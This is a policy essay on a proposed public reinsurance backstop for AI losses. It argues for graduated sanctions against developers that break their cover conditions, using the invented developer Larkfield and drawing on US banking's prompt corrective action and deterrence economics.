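# Graduated sanctions before exclusion: applying banking's prompt corrective action to a public backstop for AI losses

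## Public reinsurance for AI losses and what happens when a developer breaks its conditions

A public backstop for AI losses would be a government promise to pay for harm from artificial intelligence once losses exceed what developers, insurers and an industry pool can bear. As of December 2026, no government has made one. Academics, insurers and think tanks have proposed several versions, mostly for the United States. To get cover, a company that develops advanced AI models would usually have to test them, secure them and report what goes wrong. A government that offered such terms would eventually meet a developer that took the cover and neglected these duties. It could exclude the developer immediately, or start with milder sanctions and increase them, as American bank supervisors must do with a weakening bank.

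### Insurance and reinsurance

Insurance lets a customer replace the risk of a large loss with a small, certain payment. The customer pays the insurer a premium, usually once a year, and the insurer pays the customer's losses up to a limit in the contract. Liability insurance, the kind that matters most here, pays what the customer owes to other people it has harmed. The customer normally bears the first part of any loss, called the retention, which gives it a reason to be careful. A firm that must pay the first $10 million of every accident has a financial incentive to prevent accidents.

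Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers, which take on part of their losses in return for a premium. This lets an insurer write larger policies than its own funds would support. Insurance and reinsurance both depend on losses being mostly independent of one another. If 10,000 houses each have a small chance of burning down this year, the insurer can predict the year's total losses fairly well. Earthquake losses are harder to insure if all the houses stand on the same geological fault, because one earthquake could damage most of them at once.

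AI losses look more like earthquake losses, because many businesses could suffer them at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three providers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of businesses. They expect private insurers to absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars with some strain, but they treat losses above about $50 billion as almost uninsurable in private markets. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance, led the report.

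Actual cover is far below either figure. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million of cover against claims totaling billions of dollars. Specialist policies for businesses that use AI cover at most $25 million to $50 million.

### Three layers of cover

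Most proposals for filling this gap borrow from nuclear insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage from a reactor accident. Nuclear operators together pay about the next $13 billion through charges due after the accident, and the government backs both.

The AI version would have the same shape. The developer's retention would cover the first losses, perhaps with some private insurance above it. A pool funded jointly by the leading developers would come next, followed by the government. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025), for example, combines compulsory private insurance, an industry-run pool and federal reinsurance. CSIS argues that federal money should sit above the industry's money rather than replace it, so that developers and insurers still lose something when a disaster happens.

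The United States already runs a somewhat different backstop for terrorism losses, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how it works. Certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses. After an attack, each insurer first pays a deductible set as a percentage of its premiums, and in extreme cases the government pays most of the rest. If total insured losses stay below thresholds set in law, the Treasury must later recover much or all of its money through surcharges on commercial insurance premiums.

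That is reinsurance in the strict sense, since the government's agreement is with insurers. A government could instead cover AI developers directly. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, prefers this arrangement because it removes the intermediary and lets the government act on the incentives of the firms that create the risk. Direct coverage would also let the government bill a careless developer for a surcharge, which under reinsurance would have to pass through an insurer or the pool.

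None of this is in force for AI. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop and introduce it in stages. China's March 2026 guidelines call for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance in AI and other favoured technologies, but they do not amount to a standing promise to pay for catastrophes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) rates a government backstop highest among the possible market structures for capacity to absorb extreme losses and lowest for near-term political prospects, since no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to act together.

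### Why the cover would carry conditions

If a developer has $5 billion that a court could seize and causes a disaster that does $50 billion of damage, it is judgment-proof for nine-tenths of the harm. Its owners will therefore weigh the disaster as if it were a tenth of its real size. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gives this as one reason to require developers of the most advanced models to insure. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points to two other pressures that weaken developers' incentive to prevent disasters, the race for a very large market and the fact that one company pays for safety research while its rivals share the benefit.

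If that developer has a backstop with a retention of $1 billion, its owners stand to lose $1 billion in the disaster instead of $5 billion. The likely result is moral hazard, which means that people take more risk when somebody else will pay for it. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the American terrorism insurance programme, which they regard as a straight subsidy, has had this effect.

The government is already exposed to AI losses, even without a formal backstop. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave the victims of a major disaster without relief. Developers and their investors can already guess this, and they pay nothing for the protection. A formal backstop would at least let the government ask for something in return. Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements, transparency rules and premiums. Of these, the safety,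 security and reporting duties are the conditions of cover.

In principle, a premium that closely followed the risk could replace these conditions, but the nuclear precedent is discouraging. The government calculated its indemnity fee for a reactor by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. Trout observes that the only precaution this fee could encourage was choosing a smaller plant at the design stage. A duty to run a particular test before releasing a model governs conduct that such a crude premium would not influence.

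Ordinary insurers use conditions for the same reason. They may require a customer to meet a safety standard before they issue a policy, inspect the customer afterwards, and refuse a claim if the customer has broken the contract. Experts disagree about whether such tools make AI safer. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that lead firms to reduce the risk. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, is more hopeful, though he agrees the market needs help from public policy.

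### A developer that skips a test

Suppose a backstop exists and an invented developer, Larkfield, has joined it. Larkfield sells access to a general-purpose AI model. Its customers include a chain of hospitals, several banks and a state agency that processes unemployment claims. Larkfield has $5 billion in assets that a court could reach. Under the scheme, Larkfield pays the first $1 billion of any loss, the industry pool pays the next $10 billion and the government pays the rest.

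One condition of cover is that an independent laboratory must test each major new version, before release, for the ability to carry out destructive cyberattacks. With a rival about to launch a better model, Larkfield releases its new version without the test. The government finds out two weeks later, and nothing has gone wrong so far.

If the rules provide only for exclusion, the government must either remove Larkfield from the backstop or do nothing. Exclusion is simple and severe. It ends the public subsidy to a company that ignores the rules, and every other developer will notice. But suppose that six months later the untested model takes part in an attack that causes $50 billion of damage, and the courts hold Larkfield liable for all of it. The table shows who would bear the loss, in billions of dollars.

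| | Larkfield still has cover | Larkfield has lost the backstop | Larkfield has lost the backstop and the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Industry pool | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Government | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Victims, without compensation | 0 | 35 | 45 |

Exclusion costs Larkfield's owners another $4 billion in this disaster, but it costs the victims $35 billion, or $45 billion if the pool also expels Larkfield. Most of the penalty therefore falls on people who had no part in the decision to skip the test. This is the judgment-proof problem again, because once the loss has used up the company's assets, other people bear the cost of any further withdrawal of cover. Keeping Larkfield in the scheme but refusing the claim after the attack would have the same effect, except that the government would be refusing money to people who were already hurt.

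In practice the government might well pay them anyway. It would then be covering the losses after giving up Larkfield's premiums and its own right to inspect the company.

The other difficulty is the effect on Larkfield's customers, which depends largely on whether a developer may operate without cover. If the law or the customers' own contracts require cover, exclusion comes close to an order to stop trading. Losing insurance had a similar effect on shipping in 2012. As CSIS recounts, the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil terminals require that insurance, so the ships could not unload, and Iran's exports plummeted. The sanctions were meant to reduce those exports, whereas a government that wanted Larkfield to run one missing test would not want to stop the hospitals' software or delay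 unemployment payments.

Some customers could switch to another model quickly, but those with years of software built around Larkfield's could not. Customers would also have few other providers to choose from. CSIS reports that large companies already accept contract terms from the few leading AI providers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because they would otherwise have to do without the most advanced models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a larger disruption, a complete halt to AI development for lack of insurance, as "a pyrrhic victory" in the effort to make AI safe.

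If Larkfield may operate without cover, exclusion fails in the opposite way. The hospitals, the agency and Larkfield all carry on as before, but the government has freed the scheme's riskiest member from the scheme's rules, including the duty to test.

An official who has to sign the exclusion order will see all this and may hesitate. Larkfield's managers could have foreseen that before they skipped the test. A threat is credible if the firm expects the authority to carry it out, and the managers may reasonably have expected a written reprimand instead of exclusion.

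The alternative is graduated sanctions, penalties that increase in fixed steps as a breach worsens or continues, with exclusion last. Before excluding Larkfield, the government could charge it a premium surcharge, an extra price for its cover, until the laboratory has run the test. It could raise Larkfield's retention from $1 billion to, say, $2 billion. It could impose a deployment restriction that let Larkfield keep its present customers but barred it from signing new ones or releasing another version. And it could require a remediation plan, a binding programme with deadlines to fix whatever allowed the release. All four would penalise Larkfield while the pool and the government continued to back the claims of victims of a later accident. The higher retention would leave those victims protected only as long as Larkfield could pay it, which it could with $5 billion.

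Developers might find these penalties more believable than exclusion and still not behave better. An official may readily impose a modest surcharge, but a company competing for a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars may simply pay it and keep skipping tests. The penalties have to be mild enough for officials to use and costly enough to change what developers do.

American banking law has tried to solve a similar problem since 1991. Under prompt corrective action, supervisors must restrict a bank in set steps as its capital falls, and finally close it. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors or the deposit insurer do. In both banking and the AI case, public money stands behind a private firm's losses, and the harshest penalty also hurts the firm's customers. The cases differ in two ways. Supervisors can read a bank's capital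 from its accounts, but somebody has to discover that Larkfield skipped a test. A bank can also lose its capital through bad luck without breaking any rule, while Larkfield chose to break one.

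## Prompt corrective action in US banking law, step by step

Congress created prompt corrective action in December 1991, after a decade in which bank supervisors often let failing institutions stay open. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act added two sections to the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. Section 38 links what supervisors must do to how much capital a bank has left. Section 39 covers weaknesses in management, pay and lending that may not yet have reduced the bank's capital.

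### The failures behind the 1991 act

When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) protects its insured depositors with a fund that banks finance through premiums. Insured depositors therefore have little reason to leave a weak bank, and the bank can keep borrowing from them long after other lenders would have refused. Once the bank's capital is gone, its owners have nothing more to lose. A risky loan may restore the value of their stake if it pays off, while the fund bears the loss if it doesn't.

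Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, ran into this problem on a huge scale in the 1980s. They had used deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice to make fixed-rate home loans lasting up to 30 years. When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, many thrifts had to pay savers more than their old mortgages earned, and they used up their capital. Supervisors let many of them stay open in the hope that they would recover. A supervisor's choice to delay or soften a penalty that the rules allow or require is called forbearance. Some thrifts recovered, but others made riskier loans and lost far more.

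Commercial banks failed in large numbers too. More than 2,900 insured banks and thrifts failed in the 1980s and early 1990s, according to *Deposit Insurance* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996) puts the insurance funds' losses from the 1980s crisis at more than $125 billion.

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (April 1991) reviewed how the three federal bank supervisors had treated 72 banks that were short of capital. GAO chose the banks at random, in three locations, from those that had difficulty meeting the minimum capital standards at the start of 1988. It took equal numbers from the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). GAO concluded that the supervisors should have used stronger measures in 37 of the 72 cases.

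Twenty-two of the banks rebuilt their capital and corrected whatever had drained it. Supervisors had taken the strongest action available in 15 of those cases. Another 20 banks did neither, and supervisors had held back in 14 of those cases. The association was statistically significant, but it does not prove that tougher action saved the banks. Supervisors may have held back more often with banks already beyond help. The finding also depends on the judgment of GAO's own staff about what the strongest available action would have been.

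The supervisors held back because they did not want to scare off investors or buyers who might have put new money into the bank, or to act before capital fell below the minimum. All three agencies also preferred to work with cooperative managers. But capital was usually the last thing to weaken. In examination reports from before 1988, supervisors had already noted serious problems with loans and other assets at 61 percent of the banks, and with earnings at 71 percent.

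GAO asked Congress for a "tripwire" system in which specific signs of unsafe banking would each require a response, with more severe responses as the bank got worse. The earliest phase would have begun with weak internal controls, before many loans had gone bad. Supervisors could still have waived a step, but only with documented and approved reasons. The three agencies agreed that they should look beyond capital, but they did not want fixed measures for everything they examined and doubted that anyone could quantify how well a bank was managed. In testimony later that year, GAO applied its proposal to the Bank of New England, which had failed that January. Under the proposal, the OCC would have had to take enforcement action as early as 1985, and more forceful action by 1987 at the latest.

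In the late 1980s, the economists George Benston and George Kaufman had proposed a similar system called structured early intervention and resolution. They wanted supervisors to tighten restrictions as a bank's capital fell and to close the bank while some capital remained, so that its owners, rather than the insurer, would bear the loss. Section 38 is closer to their design than to GAO's, because nearly all its steps depend on capital. Most of the warning signs that GAO wanted supervisors to act on went into section 39, which Congress weakened three years later.

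### The five capital categories

Supervisors measure a bank's capital in two ways. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets. A risk-based ratio is capital divided by assets weighted for risk, with cash weighted at zero and an ordinary business loan counted in full. There are three risk-based ratios because regulators recognise three grades of capital. Common equity tier 1 is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, tier 1 adds certain preferred shares, and total capital adds items such as subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other creditors.

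The table gives, as percentages, the thresholds in force in June 2026 for banks that the Federal Reserve supervises. They come from *Capital measures and capital category definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

| Category | Total capital, risk-based | Tier 1, risk-based | Common equity tier 1, risk-based | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10 or more | 8 or more | 6.5 or more | 5 or more |
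| Adequately capitalized | 8 or more | 6 or more | 4.5 or more | 4 or more |
| Undercapitalized | below 8 | below 6 | below 4.5 | below 4 |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6 | below 4 | below 3 | below 3 |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2 percent of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

A bank must pass every test to count as well or adequately capitalized. The largest banks face an additional leverage test that also counts commitments outside their balance sheets. Even a bank with plenty of capital cannot rank as well capitalized while it is under a supervisor's order to maintain a specific capital level.

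Congress left most of these numbers to the supervisors, who have changed them several times. Under the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, a bank with less than $10 billion in assets that meets some other limits can ignore the risk-based ratios and count as well capitalized if its leverage ratio is above 8 percent. It previously needed more than 9 percent. A 2025 rule, which the OCC (2025) summarised, removed an extra leverage test that subsidiaries of the largest banking groups had to pass for the top category. Changes like these apply to a whole class of banks, so they are a poor way to favour a single failing bank.

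For the lowest category, Congress did set a minimum threshold in the U.S. Code of 2 percent of total assets, measured in tangible equity, which excludes assets such as goodwill that may be worth little in a failure. With the leverage minimum at 4 percent, the supervisors could have set the threshold as high as 2.6 percent, but they chose the 2 percent minimum.

### Restrictions that apply automatically

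A bank enters a category on the date its quarterly accounts are due (even if it files them late), on the date it receives a final examination report, or when its supervisor notifies it in writing. The eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action*, which covers banks that the FDIC supervises, also requires a bank to report within 15 days any event that would put it in a lower category.

Even a healthy bank may not pay a dividend, buy back its shares or pay a management fee to whoever controls it if the payment would leave it undercapitalized. This stops owners from taking their money out just before losses occur.

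An undercapitalized bank may not make any such payments, and it normally has 45 days to submit a capital restoration plan. The plan must set out the steps the bank will take, the capital it will reach each year and the business it will conduct in the meantime. The supervisor generally has 60 days to decide. It may accept the plan only if the plan rests on realistic assumptions, is likely to work and would not appreciably increase the bank's risk. The last condition addresses the thrift problem, because an owner with little left to lose might otherwise propose to win the money back on riskier loans.

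Any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will carry out the plan. The guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalized, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters. The parent's liability is the smaller of 5 percent of the bank's total assets when it became undercapitalized and the amount needed to restore its capital to the required level when it breaks the plan. Limited liability usually lets a parent avoid covering a failed subsidiary's losses, so the guarantee gives the authorities a claim on money they could not otherwise reach. If the parent refuses, the supervisor cannot accept the plan and must treat the bank as significantly undercapitalized.

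An undercapitalized bank also may not increase its average total assets from one quarter to the next unless the supervisor has accepted its plan, the growth fits the plan, and its ratio of tangible equity to assets is rising fast enough. It needs approval to buy another company, open a branch, or enter a new line of business.

A significantly undercapitalized bank also faces limits on executive pay. Without the supervisor's written approval, it may not pay a senior executive a bonus or raise the executive's pay above its average for the 12 months before the bank became undercapitalized. The supervisor may not give that approval if the bank has failed to submit an acceptable plan.

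According to the eCFR's *Mandatory and discretionary supervisory actions under section 38*, all these restrictions take effect as soon as the bank has notice of its category. Supervisors do not have to hold a hearing or issue an order first, so they cannot delay the restrictions by postponing a decision.

### Measures that supervisors choose

The supervisor has more discretion over other measures. When a bank is significantly undercapitalized, or is undercapitalized and has failed to submit or carry out an acceptable plan, the supervisor must take at least one of the measures listed in section 38. The supervisor can require the bank to sell new shares, merge with another bank, shrink, give up a risky activity or sell a subsidiary. It can also limit the interest the bank pays on deposits, restrict its dealings with sister companies, or order a new election of the board.

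The supervisor can also make the bank dismiss directors or senior executives who had held office for more than 180 days before the bank became undercapitalized. The 180-day threshold protects recent arrivals, who were perhaps hired to repair the damage. A dismissed executive may ask for the job back, but must prove that reinstatement would materially strengthen the bank.

The supervisor must order a share sale or merger, restrict dealings with sister companies and cap deposit interest rates, unless it determines that these three measures would not serve the law's purpose. That purpose is to resolve the bank's problems at the least long-term cost to the insurance fund. Supervisors can use the same list of measures against a merely undercapitalized bank, but they don't have to use any of them.

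Regulators usually give the bank notice and at least 14 days to respond before issuing an order under section 38. FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter of its enforcement manual, allows staff to skip the notice when necessary. The bank may then appeal, but the order normally stays in force during the appeal.

### Closing the bank

A critically undercapitalized bank needs the FDIC's permission for any major transaction outside its ordinary business. After 60 days it must also stop paying interest and principal on its subordinated debt, unless the FDIC makes an exception.

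Within 90 days of a bank becoming critically undercapitalized, its main supervisor must appoint a receiver to wind it up or a conservator to run it for a time. The receiver is normally the FDIC, which looks for the option that costs the deposit insurance fund least. It may pay depositors directly, or sell the deposits and some or all of the assets to another bank.

The supervisor can choose a different course only if it explains in writing why that would work better and the FDIC agrees. This permission expires after another 90 days unless the supervisor makes a new determination. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category, the supervisor must appoint a receiver, so the delay is ordinarily about a year at most.

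Even then, the bank can stay open, but only if it has positive net worth, has substantially complied with an approved plan, is profitable or shows a sustainable upward trend in earnings, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of the supervisory agency and the FDIC must also both sign a certification that the bank is viable and that they do not expect it to fail, a prediction that may soon prove wrong.

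If a bank's failure costs the fund more than $50 million, the supervisor's inspector general must normally report within six months on why the loss occurred and how the supervisor applied section 38. The public can request the report.

### Misconduct at a bank that still has capital

Larkfield, the hypothetical AI developer, skipped a safety test while it still had $5 billion. The closest provision in section 38 for this kind of misconduct is subsection (g), which applies if a bank is in an unsafe condition or has not corrected a poor examination rating for matters such as management or loan quality. After giving the bank notice and a chance for a hearing, the supervisor may treat it as if it were one capital category lower. However, the supervisor may not move a bank from significantly to critically undercapitalized, so misconduct alone cannot start the 90-day countdown to receivership.

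Supervisors have rarely used this power. GAO reported in 2007 that the OCC had used it twice since 1992 and the other agencies never had. The time the procedure takes may be one reason. Under the FDIC's rules, the bank has 14 days to respond, the hearing may begin up to 30 days after the bank asks for one, and the decision may follow up to 60 days after the record closes. Supervisors instead told GAO that they preferred cease-and-desist orders, which can deal with several faults at once and do not depend on the bank's capital category.

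Their reluctance may have delayed restrictions on the First National Bank of Keystone, which grew quickly through risky lending and kept inaccurate accounts. The Treasury's inspector general noted that if the OCC had downgraded Keystone after an examination in late 1997, it could have restricted one of the bank's main sources of growth about six months earlier. But the inspector general doubted that this would have worked, because Keystone deliberately ignored the restrictions once they took effect.

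Section 39 was meant to deal with problems before they reduced a bank's capital. In its original form, supervisors had to write standards for management, pay, asset quality and earnings, including numerical ones for asset quality and earnings. After complaints about the burden on banks, Congress dropped the numerical requirement in 1994 and allowed the agencies to issue guidelines instead of regulations. They chose guidelines, which let them decide whether to act. When a bank falls short of a standard, its supervisor may now ask for a plan to correct the fault. The supervisor must issue a public order only if the bank fails to submit an acceptable plan or to carry it out. Supervisors have used section 39 for narrow faults, such as poor preparation for the year 2000 computer problem, at banks whose managers were willing to cooperate. The failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in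 2023 prompted new proposals for triggers other than capital.

The banking sanction most like excluding Larkfield from a backstop is termination of deposit insurance, which falls under section 8(a) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act rather than either of those sections. The FDIC can terminate a bank's insurance for unsafe practices or violations of law. The process is slow, with formal notice, time for correction and a hearing. After termination, existing deposits, less any withdrawals, stay insured for between six months and two years, while new deposits lose protection immediately. Customers therefore have time to move their money, but an AI backstop that simply cancelled Larkfield's cover would leave the victims of the next accident with no comparable protection.

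### One bank's decline in numbers

Millbrook, an invented bank, has $1 billion in total assets, $700 million in risk-weighted assets and $80 million in capital. All its capital is common equity, so its three risk-based ratios are identical, and it will fall below the 10, 8 and 6 percent thresholds for total capital first. Each quarter it writes off business loans, which reduces its capital and both measures of its assets by the same amount. The table shows its position on the dates its quarterly accounts are due.

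| Accounts due | Capital, $ million | Risk-based ratio, % | Leverage ratio, % | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 | 80 | 11.4 | 8.0 | Well capitalized |
| April 30 | 60 | 8.8 | 6.1 | Adequately capitalized |
| July 30 | 50 | 7.5 | 5.2 | Undercapitalized |
| October 30 | 35 | 5.3 | 3.7 | Significantly undercapitalized |
| January 30 | 18 | 2.8 | 1.9 | Critically undercapitalized |

In April, Millbrook has $680 million in risk-weighted assets and needs $54.4 million of capital to stay adequately capitalized. It has $60 million, so it may pay a dividend of up to $5.6 million.

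By July Millbrook is undercapitalized, even though its leverage ratio is still above the 5 percent required of a well capitalized bank. It is only $3.6 million short. Its plan is due by September 13, and the bank cannot grow until the supervisor accepts it. Its parent company signs the guarantee, which can cost the parent at most $48.5 million, equal to 5 percent of Millbrook's assets in July. The supervisor accepts the plan in early October.

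New losses then put Millbrook in breach of the plan. On October 30 it needs another $17.4 million, which the parent now owes. Payment would end the decline, but suppose the parent has no money because Millbrook was its only valuable business. The supervisor must now choose at least one measure from the list, so it orders Millbrook to sell shares or find a buyer, but nobody wants the shares or the bank.

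On January 30 the bank becomes critically undercapitalized, and the supervisor has until April 30 to appoint a receiver or justify another course. Millbrook's accounts still show $18 million more in assets than in debts. If the assets sell for 5 percent less than their book value, the sale brings in $891 million against debts of $920 million, and most or all of the shortfall of about $29 million would fall on the fund. A sale at the same discount the previous October would have left a shortfall of about $13 million. Closing a bank before its capital runs out protects the fund only if the bank's assets are worth roughly what its accounts show.

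### Small Business Bank, 2026

On June 29, 2026, the Federal Reserve used section 38 against Small Business Bank, which had a single branch in Lenexa, Kansas. The order, *Prompt Corrective Action Directive Issued Upon Consent* (2026), followed a finding that the bank had become significantly undercapitalized by June 18. The bank had 30 days to raise new capital, complete a sale or merger, or become adequately capitalized again in some other way.

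The directive contained all three measures that section 38 presumes. It demanded new capital or a buyer, restricted dealings with sister companies, and barred the bank from taking new deposits at above-market interest rates without permission. It also repeated the automatic limits on dividends, executive pay, growth and new business, and required monthly progress reports. The Federal Reserve did not order anyone's dismissal.

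On July 17, before the 30 days ran out, the Kansas state regulator closed the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver. Continuing operating losses had left the bank critically undercapitalized, according to the Kansas Office of the State Bank Commissioner (2026). Another Kansas bank took over substantially all the deposits. Customers could use cheques and cash machines over the weekend, and the branch reopened under its new owner on Monday. The FDIC (2026) estimated that the failure would cost the fund $5.7 million, almost 8 percent of the $73 million in assets that the bank had reported in March.

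Supervisors had known about the bank's weaknesses for years. Banking Dive reports that the Federal Reserve had issued a cease-and-desist order in 2023 over problems including staffing, internal controls, lending and capital. The next year, examiners found new and continuing deficiencies. Section 38 applied only when there were 18 days left. That order of events is common. GAO examined 18 banks and thrifts that went through prompt corrective action between 2001 and 2005, and most were under at least one enforcement action before they became undercapitalized. GAO did not choose the 18 at random, but its staff had found the same pattern in 1991.

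The Kansas case therefore offers little evidence about whether early restrictions can rescue a bank. Supervisors took the last step quickly, but the bank was very small and a buyer was available. Prompt corrective action faced a much harder test from 2007 to 2010.

### What an imitator would have to copy

A government that wanted a version of prompt corrective action for AI developers would need to reproduce four features.

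1. The trigger is a measured fact. Supervisors and banks can both calculate a capital ratio, so there is less to argue about once it falls below 8 percent. The measurement still has to be accurate. At Superior Bank, which failed in 2001, inflated asset values hid the true position, and supervisors applied the restrictions too late to contain the loss. A skipped safety test would be easy to define as a trigger but harder to detect.

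2. Some steps are automatic. The limits on dividends, growth and pay start when the bank has notice of its category, and officials use their discretion mainly to add to them. If an AI backstop merely allowed officials to impose a surcharge or a deployment restriction, it would resemble section 39, which supervisors have used sparingly.

3. Each stage has a deadline, and delay requires effort. The bank has 45 days to produce a plan. A supervisor that wants to keep a critically undercapitalized bank open must give written reasons, obtain the FDIC's agreement and do so again every 90 days.

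4. The final step removes the firm's owners and managers while protecting its customers. Small Business Bank's depositors kept their insurance when the bank closed. Excluding Larkfield would do the reverse. An AI scheme would need its own equivalent of a receiver, or at least a period in which cover continued for people whom the developer's existing products might harm.

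## Why smaller penalties may be believed when exclusion is not

Economists usually analyse deterrence by comparing what a firm gains from breaking a rule with what it can expect to lose. The approach goes back to an article that Gary Becker published in 1968. In its simplest form, a penalty deters a breach if

chance of the penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the breach.

Suppose that losing the backstop would cost Larkfield 100 and that the government excludes a developer after 5 percent of breaches. The expected cost of exclusion is then 5 per breach. A premium surcharge of 10 that the government imposes after 90 percent of breaches has an expected cost of 9. If skipping a required test is worth 7 to Larkfield, the surcharge deters the breach but the threat of exclusion doesn't.

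This result depends on invented numbers. Exclusion is ten times as large a penalty as the surcharge, so it would be the better deterrent if the government used it after more than 9 percent of breaches. The case for smaller penalties rests on the factual claim that officials' willingness to impose a penalty falls faster than its size rises. It also assumes that managers judge a small chance of a huge loss by multiplying the loss by its probability. Managers who dread ruin would give exclusion more weight than its expected loss of 5.

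The chance of a penalty depends on whether the government discovers the breach and then decides to act. The 5 and 90 percent figures assume that it discovers every breach. The table shows what happens if it discovers only half.

| Penalty | Size | Breaches discovered, % | Penalty imposed after discovery, % | Expected cost | Deters a breach worth 7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 | No |
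| Surcharge | 10 | 100 | 90 | 9 | Yes |
| Exclusion | 100 | 50 | 5 | 2.5 | No |
| Surcharge | 10 | 50 | 90 | 4.5 | No |

If half the breaches go undiscovered, the surcharge would have to rise to about 16 to work. A heavier penalty may also lead the authority to monitor less. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) models an authority that has not committed to gathering information. When the penalty rises, that authority monitors less, and firms break the rules as often as before.

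### Why an authority backs down

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why even a well-meaning government may fail to carry out its threats. One of their examples was a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. It could announce that it will never pay for dams there. But once people have built houses, dams are worth their cost, so the government builds them. People foresee this and build despite the announcement. Economists call a policy time-inconsistent if the government will no longer want to follow it when the time comes to act.

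Exclusion has the same weakness. The government loses nothing by threatening it before Larkfield breaks a condition. But suppose that, after a breach, exclusion would do 30 units of damage to Larkfield's customers and to possible victims, while the warning to other developers would be worth 12. A surcharge would do 1 unit of damage and provide a warning worth 4. An official who adds up these effects will impose the surcharge and keep Larkfield in the scheme, and Larkfield's managers can work this out before they decide about the test.

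Officials may also find a severe penalty hard to defend. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that regulators mainly ask firms to set up systems for governing AI, and that even a good system only reduces risk. Regulators therefore struggle to justify stringent penalties for isolated failures. Larkfield skipped its test deliberately, which weakens its case, but it could still call the breach a single lapse by an otherwise compliant company.

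The size of the firm probably matters too. *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard?* (Kim, 2013) estimates that a bankrupt American bank would have a 36 percent chance of being rescued if it was small and a 76 percent chance if it was large. These figures are inferred from a model of banks' investment and financing decisions, not counted from actual rescues. If AI developers are similar, a threat of exclusion will be hardest to believe for the company whose exclusion would do the most damage.

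A mandatory rule is meant to change the official's incentives. Prompt corrective action does this by making some steps automatic and attaching consequences to delaying others. In the example, exclusion leaves the public worse off by 18, so the official will obey a rule requiring it only if breaking the rule seems worse than that. Much weaker consequences would be enough to make the official obey a rule requiring the surcharge.

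Reaching the 90 percent in the example would probably require a rule that makes the surcharge automatic, even though in theory the official already wants to impose it and hardly needs a rule. The bank supervisors whom GAO reviewed in 1991 often held back from measures far milder than closure. An official may put off even a modest penalty to preserve a good working relationship with the firm.

Rules also have drawbacks. Kocherlakota (2017), in *Rules versus Discretion*, argues that the Federal Reserve aimed for too slow a recovery in 2009 and 2010 partly because a standard formula for setting interest rates influenced its judgment too much. In his theoretical model, society is better off giving a central bank discretion as long as the bank's bias towards inflation is small enough. Applied to the backstop, this favours a binding rule for exclusion, because officials are most tempted to back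 down from that penalty, but a rule is also hardest to enforce there.

A strict rule can also make customers leave sooner. In the model in *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution* (Schilling, 2017), depositors run on a bank more often if they know the regulator will step in after fewer withdrawals. Larkfield's customers might similarly cancel their contracts as an automatic exclusion approached, even if Larkfield was about to fix the problem.

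### Models of bank closure

Economists have studied this problem most closely in banking, where the last step is closure. Mailath and Mester (1994), in *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure*, treat closure as a game between a bank and an authority that is free to decide what to do when the time comes. The bank acts on the decision it expects. The authority again faces time inconsistency, because the closure policy it would like banks to expect may differ from the one it will want to carry out.

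Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2019), in *Bank Capital Forbearance*, apply similar reasoning to a milder step, forcing a weak bank to raise capital. In their model, the supervisor cannot commit in advance, has limited capacity and knows that intervention may cost public money. Banks have less incentive to comply when they doubt that the supervisor will act, especially if they are deeply in debt. A less credible supervisor therefore intervenes in more banks, but also fails to act on more weak ones. Banks can doubt smaller penalties, just as they doubt closure, if those penalties are expensive to impose.

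Authorities also find it harder to act when many firms are in trouble at once. *Too many to fail*, by Acharya and Yorulmazer, models a banking system in which healthy banks can buy the failed ones if only a few fail. If many fail together, there are too few buyers, and the regulator's best choice by then is to rescue some or all of them. Banks anticipate this and make similar investments so that if they fail, they fail together. Small banks have the stronger incentive to do so, since a large one may expect a rescue even if it fails alone. AI developers could get the same protection without coordinating. If competition led four of the five largest to skip the same test, the government could hardly exclude all four.

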